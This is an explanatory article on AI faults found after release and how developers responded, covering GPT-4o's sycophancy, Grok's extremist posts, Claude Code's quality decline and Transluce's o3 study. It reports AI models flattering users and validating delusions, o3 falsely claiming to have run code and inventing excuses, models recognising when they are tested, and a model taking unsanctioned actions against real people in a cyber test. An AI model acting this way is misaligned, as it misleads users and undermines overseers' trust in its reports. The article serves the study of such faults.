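# AI misbehaviour found after release by outside researchers and users, and how developers respond

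## What is found only after release, and who finds it?

The companies that train and release artificial intelligence (AI) models, called developers, test them before release, but some faults are found only once the public starts using them. A customer may find a fault by chance, or an academic may find it by looking for it, and the developer then has to hear about it. The developer may fix the fault, dispute it, or do neither.

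The vocabulary comes from safety engineering and computer security. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate a written or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard or vulnerability is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers say hazard, and security professionals say vulnerability when they mean a threat to software. Flaw is the widest of these terms. A chatbot that would recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine if asked has a flaw from the day of its release, and an incident occurs when it gives a real patient that advice.

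Some flaws appear in ordinary use and others only under deliberate attack. Misbehaviour is conduct that the developer did not intend or says it does not want, such as the flattery that users noticed in OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. It affects people who have done nothing unusual, so how often it happens matters most. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Someone has to set out to find it, and its seriousness depends more on how much skill it takes and what an attacker gains. The FLARE-AI form accordingly has separate questions on whether a flaw has already caused harm and whether a person with bad intent could use it. Some cases fit neither description well. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from its exchanges on Twitter, began posting racist and misogynistic messages in less than 24 hours, after users treated it in ways its developers had not foreseen,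 as Shen, DeVos and colleagues recount in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021).

### Why testing before release misses faults

Some faults are found only after release because they are too rare to show up in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may answer safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If a fault appears in a share *p* of replies, the chance that *n* independent test replies all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test of 1,000 typical replies will therefore miss a fault that appears 35 times in 100,000 replies about 70% of the time. A test of a million replies will miss a fault that appears once in ten million about 90% of the time, yet that fault would appear about a hundred times in a billion replies.

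Testers can search where they expect trouble instead of sampling at random, but then they learn little about ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes the usual tests as too narrow and skewed towards prompts chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Models can also recognise these tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, against 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. That result shows only that the model can tell the difference when asked, but GPT-5.2 also remarked unprompted in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real traffic.

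Benchmarks can miss a fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that researchers tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs, but scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

Williams and colleagues tried to predict faults before release by taking the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, having a newer model write the next reply, and counting the faults. In hindsight, this would have caught "calculator hacking", a fault that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, however, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A developer can therefore make large errors even when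 it replays its own traffic. Outsiders do not have that traffic, and predictions from an older public collection of chats had larger errors on average.

Outside testers also get little time. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time does not help a team find a problem that none of its members thinks of. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image captioning system and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

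Many tests consist of one question and one answer, but users may talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. The following May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to catch risk that emerges over time.

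Developers also keep changing the product after release. They rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and add tools around the model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within the life of one release than between one release and the next. They caution that system-prompt updates confound the comparison. Those updates still matter to anyone relying on a test from before release, because the system that passed may differ from the one in use a month later.

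### The finders and their ties

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort evaluations by independence. First-party work happens inside the company, second-party work happens under a contract with it, and third-party work involves no contract. They add that all three categories have grey areas. An academic with no contract may still depend on the developer for research access, and a nonprofit may criticise one company while testing for another.

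| Finder | What they can do | Possible ties to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Meet the system in real settings, in great numbers and over long periods | Usually only an account and its terms of service |
| Academics | Run controlled comparisons and publish the method | Grants, special access, past or future jobs |
| Nonprofits | Keep records of incidents and test repeatedly over years | Donations or paid testing work |
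| Journalists | Gather cases from many users and press the company for an answer | Licensing deals between publisher and developer |
| Other companies | See the model fail inside their own products, or test it as a business | Customer, supplier or competitor |
| Government testers | Examine dangerous abilities, sometimes with safeguards off | Access that the developer grants by agreement |

Government testers have the deepest access of these groups and can lose it most easily. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cyber safeguards, had taken unsanctioned actions against real people during a cybersecurity test. The institute's access to newer models then shrank. In September, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit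 its latest model. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. In October the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of the July incident, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

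### Everyday algorithm auditing

Users can come across faults without anyone's permission. Shen and colleagues coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the ways users detect, understand and question problematic machine behaviour through day-to-day use of a system. They collected 15 cases, from search engines to credit cards, and described four phases: someone initiates the audit, others become aware of it, users form and test hypotheses, and ideally a remedy follows, though many audits stop before that point.

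In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and Twitter's automatic preview cropped the colleague out. He flipped the image and got the same result. Other users then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that his red tie was the cause, so the tester swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter, which had said that it tested the service for bias before using it, promised to rely less on the cropping model and give users more control.

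In a picture posted in January 2019, the same software had cropped out the heads of two women but not those of the two men beside them. Few people pursued the issue, and it led to no change. Shen and colleagues offer possible reasons for the difference, including the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020, but leave the question open.

The publicity a complaint receives is a poor guide to whether it is right. Small business owners suspected the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, and plaintiffs filed almost 700 lawsuits, but none succeeded and nobody proved the bias. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question found that the site still calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. They were right, but they had no forum and could only complain in their reviews, so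 the problem drew little attention. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1.

Shen and colleagues started from cases they already knew and found the rest by searching news and social media. Their collection therefore over-represents faults that became public, and it cannot show how many users notice a fault and tell nobody. It does show that users catch faults that professional audits miss. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites later behavioural studies on why users are so effective at this. "Everyday users" are not always amateurs. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, began her study of discriminatory advertising after an ordinary search for her own name showed an advertisement linking it to an arrest record.

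### How software security came to accept outside reports

The argument over whether to reveal weaknesses is older than computers; Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* traces it to an 1853 treatise on locks. For software, the turning point came in 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It infected several thousand computers at a time when, according to CERIAS (2023), a security research centre at Purdue University, fewer than 100,000 were probably connected to the internet. O'Reilly's *CERT's Current Process* reports that the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded organisation in the United States, opened that year in response. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosure between software makers and the people who find flaws ever since, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

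Relations between companies and researchers were often bad. Companies dismissed some flaws as theoretical, and some researchers published almost at once. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* describes one who gave Microsoft 24 hours before publishing. From October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) would by default publish each vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active exploitation.

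Companies began paying for bug reports in 1995, when Netscape offered cash and merchandise to people who reported security bugs in a test version of its browser. Fisher, in *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, writes that these "bug bounties" really took off with a Mozilla programme in 2004. Many firms still had no way to receive reports. Decipher's *Uprising in the Valley* describes researchers who found a vulnerability in each of 100 Silicon Valley companies but had very little success telling the companies.

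AI developers adopted some of these arrangements late and piecemeal. About 2,200 people tested eight language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. A year later, Axios reported in *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) that companies still had no standard way to accept such testers' findings. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2026 that flaw reporting for AI was "decades behind" software's.

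### The route of a finding

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the steps from discovering a software flaw to installing a fix. Handling AI misbehaviour involves similar steps, but the misbehaviour is harder to reproduce because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Customers of an online model also have no patch to install, so the developer can change the system without their knowing.

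1. Someone notices the fault. Invented facts in fluent prose are easy to miss, and a user who sees one odd answer may take it for a fluke.
2. The finder reproduces it. A single output is enough if the system should never produce it, as when Google Photos attached a racist label to pictures of Black people. A claim of bias needs many comparisons, and Longpre and Appel want reports to state how often the bad output appears. The attempt can fail simply because the developer has updated the model in the meantime.
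3. The finder reports it. Many researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know which channels existed. A transferable flaw, one that affects models from several developers at once, requires a separate report to each, and a finder who tells only one leaves the others exposed.
4. The developer checks the report and sorts it by urgency. Its staff need to know the version and whether the finder used the website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave such details to free text.
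5. The developer fixes the fault, for instance by retraining the model, editing the system prompt or returning to an earlier version. The repair may be too narrow. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at DEF CON, told Axios that one-off reports do not get to the underlying reason why someone could break a model. Google announced in 2020 that it had dealt with gender stereotypes in its translations, and in 2021 users found them again in other languages.
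6. The developer explains in public what went wrong and what it changed, as Twitter did on its blog. If it makes a silent change instead, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the fault has gone or has only become rarer.

These steps do not always come in order. CERT/CC notes that phases may recur within a single case, since each recipient may need to validate a report again. With AI, publication can come before any report. People post many jailbreaks straight to social media, where the developer may learn of them at the same time as everyone else.

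## What happens when users notice a fault first?

Developers often learn about ordinary misbehaviour the same way they learn about jailbreaks, from screenshots on social media. An early case was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, using OpenAI's technology. In long conversations it made threatening remarks, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the episode also started a discussion inside OpenAI about how such models might manipulate people. Two years later OpenAI had to deal with a fault of this kind in ChatGPT.

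### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away that ChatGPT now flattered them absurdly. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential.

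Other replies were more worrying. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which a person claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and GPT-4o enthusiastically encouraged them. This fault is called sycophancy, the tendency of a model to please the user at the expense of honesty or usefulness. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction to avoid it.

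OpenAI's staff watched early usage and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began rolling back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Altman admitted on X that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". On Tuesday afternoon he said the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users should get it later that day.

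OpenAI then published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to "short-term feedback" and thanked the users who had spoken up. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin" on his blog (Willison 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, described how the company trains and tests its updates. Willison compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

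#### How the training may have gone wrong

OpenAI updates GPT-4o through post-training, which adjusts a model that has already learned from a large body of text. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good example replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

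The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI found the signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how this can happen, using invented numbers because OpenAI's account gives none. Suppose the total reward is *R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂, where *r*₁ is the primary signal, *r*₂ is user feedback and the *w*s are their weights. An honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest reply gets the higher reward, 0.95 to 0.63. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply gets the higher reward, 0.78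 to 0.70, and training will push the model towards flattery although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI presented this as an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the same diagnosis with more confidence. They write that teams at OpenAI examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

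Some evidence suggested that the system prompt also contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden prompt before and after the rollback. According to Fortune (2025), the earlier version in his post included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI's longer account mentions the system prompt only as part of the fix. Outsiders could not determine whether the prompt contributed, because the company changed it on Sunday and began replacing the model on Monday, and they had no way to run the new model with the old prompt.

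#### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally gave good results, but none of those in the launch process tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests more to track overall progress than to block launches.

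The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage. Users seemed to like it, and four employees told the Times that users were also more likely to come back to this version every day. Such a test has much the same weakness as the new reward signal, because a reply that earns a thumbs-up by flattery in training will probably earn one in the test too. Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, suggested that the test could also mislead because people may prefer a flattering answer in a single side-by-side comparison but find the flattery unbearable when it is in every answer.

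Before a launch, people who know the Model Spec well spend time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". In its second account, the company wrote that some of these testers had felt the model was "slightly off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal Slack channel specifically to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had a warning from its own experts before the release and gave more weight to the user metrics. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

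#### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let users opt in to an early "alpha" version. The company had not announced the details of the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It said it would tell users about subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

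The rollback fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced, but this was one of the "last couple" of updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases cannot be used to measure the harm done by the April update, which was fully live for only a few days, but they show that rolling it back did not end the wider problem.

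Later models did improve. GPT-5, which OpenAI made the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. The nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had earlier worked with OpenAI on a study of users' wellbeing, also found a significant improvement. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described deployment simulations in 2026, which suggests that the company kept working on its tests. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches, because it may cancel a launch internally without leaving any public trace.

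In September 2025, paying users noticed that ChatGPT was moving some of their messages from the model they had chosen to a stricter one. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many were furious. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the company had begun testing a "safety routing system" for sensitive and emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had described something similar earlier that month, but The Decoder points out that the earlier post concerned moments of "acute distress", and that ChatGPT revealed a switch only to users who asked which model was active. This fell short of the openness that OpenAI had promised in May.

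The commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" because the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-4o had succeeded largely because OpenAI trained it on the answers people chose in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Altman referred to such signals again in a later memo to staff. OpenAI thus still had a reason to use the kind of feedback that had contributed to the fault.

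### Grok's posts, May to July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs its chatbot Grok on the social network X, where the bot replies to people in public. Anyone could therefore read its faulty answers and compare them with others.

On 14 May 2025 users noticed that Grok was raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about why business software is hard to replace. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the behaviour stopped after a few hours. xAI did not comment until late the next day, CNBC Africa reported. It then said that someone had bypassed its review of prompt changes and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m., telling the bot to give a specific response on a political topic.

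xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks on its employees and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. VentureBeat noted that the company named nobody and gave no technical detail of the change or of how it slipped through. An outsider could confirm the odd replies but had to take the explanation on trust. xAI had also used this explanation before. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it had blamed an unauthorised change in February too, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

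#### The antisemitic posts of July

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The new published prompt told the bot to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, linked these instructions to a shift to the right that users had noticed. The article appeared on the morning of Tuesday 8 July, about seven hours before xAI stopped the bot.

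By then a much worse fault had begun. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how, on Tuesday, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes about a surname. Some users goaded it, but it also made Nazi references without being asked. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction that day, and the bot stopped giving written answers. That night Grok's official account acknowledged the posts and announced measures against hate speech. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot, though fewer governments responded than later did over Grok's image abuse.

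Musk's first explanation, on Wednesday, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the company apologised late on Friday and gave a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update had brought old instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what each one did, and identified three lines as the cause. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the other two instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts when it should have refused to engage with them. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

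Outsiders could check only part of this. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it. If the line came from obsolete code, as xAI claimed, that could explain its absence, but it would also mean that Grok had been running on instructions the public had never seen, less than two months after xAI promised to let people review every change. Willison recommended publishing new prompts to GitHub automatically when they go into use, because doing it by hand was "clearly not adequate".

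The timing gives xAI's account some support. The "politically incorrect" instruction was already in the prompt on Monday, and the flood of antisemitic posts came on Tuesday, after the late-night update. The instruction may still have contributed. Removing lines one at a time from the system as it was then would help separate the causes, but only xAI could do that. In its statement, xAI gave its conclusion without the test results.

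#### What outsiders could do with the published prompts

Published prompts also allow more systematic tests. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper's reporters applied old versions of Grok's prompt through its programming interface and asked 41 political questions under each. With the May prompt, Grok avoided a direct answer when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the early July prompt, it named the left. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy, although it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the difference. The method can only recreate what xAI published, so it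 would have missed the old instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts.

Users found another fault that same week. Grok 4, a new version of the model, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, saw posts about this and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. The reasoning summary that Grok displays to users showed it searching X for Musk's posts before it answered "Israel". The results varied. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine", and when Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", he got a long comparison of both sides.

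Willison then asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions to its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. His best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. On 15 July, four days after his post, xAI gave essentially this explanation and added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis". Willison (2025), in *xAI*, links to this change on GitHub and to a second one, which instructed the model not to rely on outside sources about its own identity. The second change addressed a related fault in which Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. In this case an outsider could reproduce the fault, form a hypothesis about its cause and read the fix.

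That depends on xAI continuing to publish. In November 2025, xAI and Anthropic were the only two of eight developers that published system prompts for their leading chatbots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). As of September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had last updated its collection of Grok prompts on 18 November 2025, although it had updated several of its other projects in summer 2026. The page did not show whether the prompts had stayed the same since November or xAI had stopped publishing changes.

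### Claude Code, March to April 2026

A decline in the quality of a coding assistant's work is harder to show in a screenshot than an offensive post is. Programmers give the assistant long tasks, its results vary between attempts, and a user who gets poor work may have set a harder problem. Anthropic had two long disputes in less than a year over whether its coding assistant had become worse.

In August 2025, Claude users reported worse or inconsistent answers. The problem had looked like ordinary variation but turned out to be three separate bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One bug affected a small percentage of requests to the Sonnet 4 model from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse in its last week (Willison, *Anthropic status*, 2025). Anthropic published a technical postmortem on 17 September, the same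 day it closed the case on its status page (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). In the postmortem, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company denied making its models worse when demand was high.

The same suspicion returned in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, a tool that reads, writes and runs code on a programmer's computer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that heavy users found it ignoring instructions, taking inappropriate shortcuts and making more mistakes on complex work. The most detailed complaint was an analysis on GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She found that from late February into early March, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once. It also stopped too early more often, and it asked for unnecessary permission.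 She connected these changes with the model reasoning less, and called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in early April. In *Issue*, a discussion thread about the analysis, he thanked her for its depth but disputed part of her reading. He wrote that Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, and that this did not affect the reasoning itself. He also noted that in March Anthropic had lowered the default "effort", a setting for how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. The company did so because users complained that Claude used too many tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure use. Many users replied that Anthropic had not made this change clear enough, but Cherny maintained that the company had notified them through a pop-up in Claude Code.

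On 23 April the company published a fuller account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort. Its tests had shown slightly poorer results in return for much shorter waits. It later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March it changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The program was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. Claude carried on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
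- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

This account supports much of what the users had reported. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Laurenzo was right that something had reduced the reasoning available to Claude Code, even if she partly misread the evidence. When Cherny replied to her, the bug of 26 March was still discarding reasoning in some sessions, and his explanation did not cover it. The bug could also explain why a research manager at Microsoft found the tool "extremely sloppy" even with effort set to the maximum, which the effort setting cannot explain. But the account does not explain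 everything, because Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to late February, before the first of the three changes.

Anthropic had been looking into the complaints since early March. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use of the tool. Many of its staff used a test build of Claude Code that differed from the public one. Even in the public build, an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed hid the bug in most sessions. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause. It shipped the third change during the same investigation, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem.

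Anthropic again denied intentionally degrading its models. Critics, including some competitors, had suspected it of saving computing power because demand had outgrown supply. The account shows that the lower effort setting was deliberate and that Anthropic expected slightly poorer answers, but gives long waits and users' usage limits as the reasons. Without access to the company's records, outsiders cannot check whether a shortage of computing power also played a part.

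The company said that users who sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples" had made the repairs possible, and it reset every subscriber's usage limits. It promised to have more of its staff use the public build and to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model. It also promised a longer trial, more tests and a gradual release for any change that might make Claude less capable.

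### Speed and depth of the responses

The times below are measured from when the fault went live, if the developer has said when that was, because nobody reliably recorded the first complaint. Grok's searches have no known start date, so their times are measured from Willison's post. An acknowledgement here is a public statement that something had gone wrong. Cherny's replies in early April do not count as one for Claude Code as a whole, because he defended the lower effort setting as a response to feedback.

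Developers seem to have acted faster when a fault was more visible. Grok's posts were public and GPT-4o's flattery reached users across ChatGPT, and xAI and OpenAI both acted within days. The worst of the Claude Code bugs affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and Anthropic's staff could not see it at first. Anthropic's explanation was slower than xAI's but more useful. xAI described the May incident in less than two days but left out how it had happened, whereas Anthropic's account of Claude Code took seven weeks and gave dates, causes and fixes for each change. These cases all became news, so they cannot show how developers treat complaints that attract little attention.

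| Case | Time to acknowledgement | Time to fix | Depth of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Within 5 days | 3 days to the prompt change, about 5 to the rollback; the restored version was also sycophantic | High in the second account, after 8 days: training, tests and the decision to launch. Outsiders could not check the cause |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Less than 2 days | A few hours | Low: the time and general purpose of the change, but not who made it or how |
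| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Less than 1 day | 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot; the repair followed within days | Medium, after 4 days: xAI quoted the lines it blamed, but at least one was missing from its published prompts |
| Grok 4 searching for Musk's views, July 2025 | 4 days after Willison's post | By the same day | High for its size: a cause that matched an outsider's analysis and a repair that anyone could read |
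| Claude quality bugs, August 2025 | About 5 weeks at most | About 30 days for the longest bug with published dates | High: a technical postmortem after 6 weeks |
| Claude Code decline, March 2026 | 50 days from the first change | 34, 15 and 4 days for the three changes | High: dates, causes, the reasons tests missed them, and planned changes |

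## What happens when researchers test a released model?

The users in these cases could show that a fault existed, but could rarely say how often it occurred or what triggered it. Researchers who test a released model try to answer both questions by planning their prompts, repeating them many times and comparing models. Their results seldom cause the uproar that Grok's posts did, so developers are under less pressure to reply, and the effects of a study can be hard to see.

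A study can have four outcomes, sometimes more than one at once:

- A fix: the developer changes the released system so that the fault disappears or becomes rarer.
- A change in training or testing: the developer trains later models differently, or adds a test that they must take before release.
- New research by the lab: the developer's own researchers investigate the fault and publish what they learn.
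- No visible reply: the developer makes no public response and outsiders see no change. It may still have acted in private.

### Transluce and o3's imaginary laptop

OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 16 April 2025. The same day, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI had let Transluce test o3 before the release, so the research was not purely external. But the researchers also found related behaviour in o1 and o3-mini, which the public had been using for months.

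To test whether o3 described its own actions truthfully, the team generated more than 1,000 conversations with it. People wrote some of the prompts, and AI "investigator agents" wrote the others. These agents are programs that talk to a model and steer it towards a suspected fault. The researchers then searched the conversations with Docent, their own tool, which uses a language model to find passages that match a description.

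o3 had no means of running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have done so on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT. The researchers also counted 352 instances in which it gave detailed justifications for code that it had supposedly run. In one conversation a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 supplied a number that it claimed to have checked with a program. When the user objected that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake and claimed that the real prime was lost because it had closed the program.

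The 71 transcripts can't show how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the testers were looking for it. The version of o3 in ChatGPT could also run code, so it had less occasion to falsely claim that it had. But OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than its GPT models, which suggests that something in how OpenAI trained or ran the reasoning models contributed.

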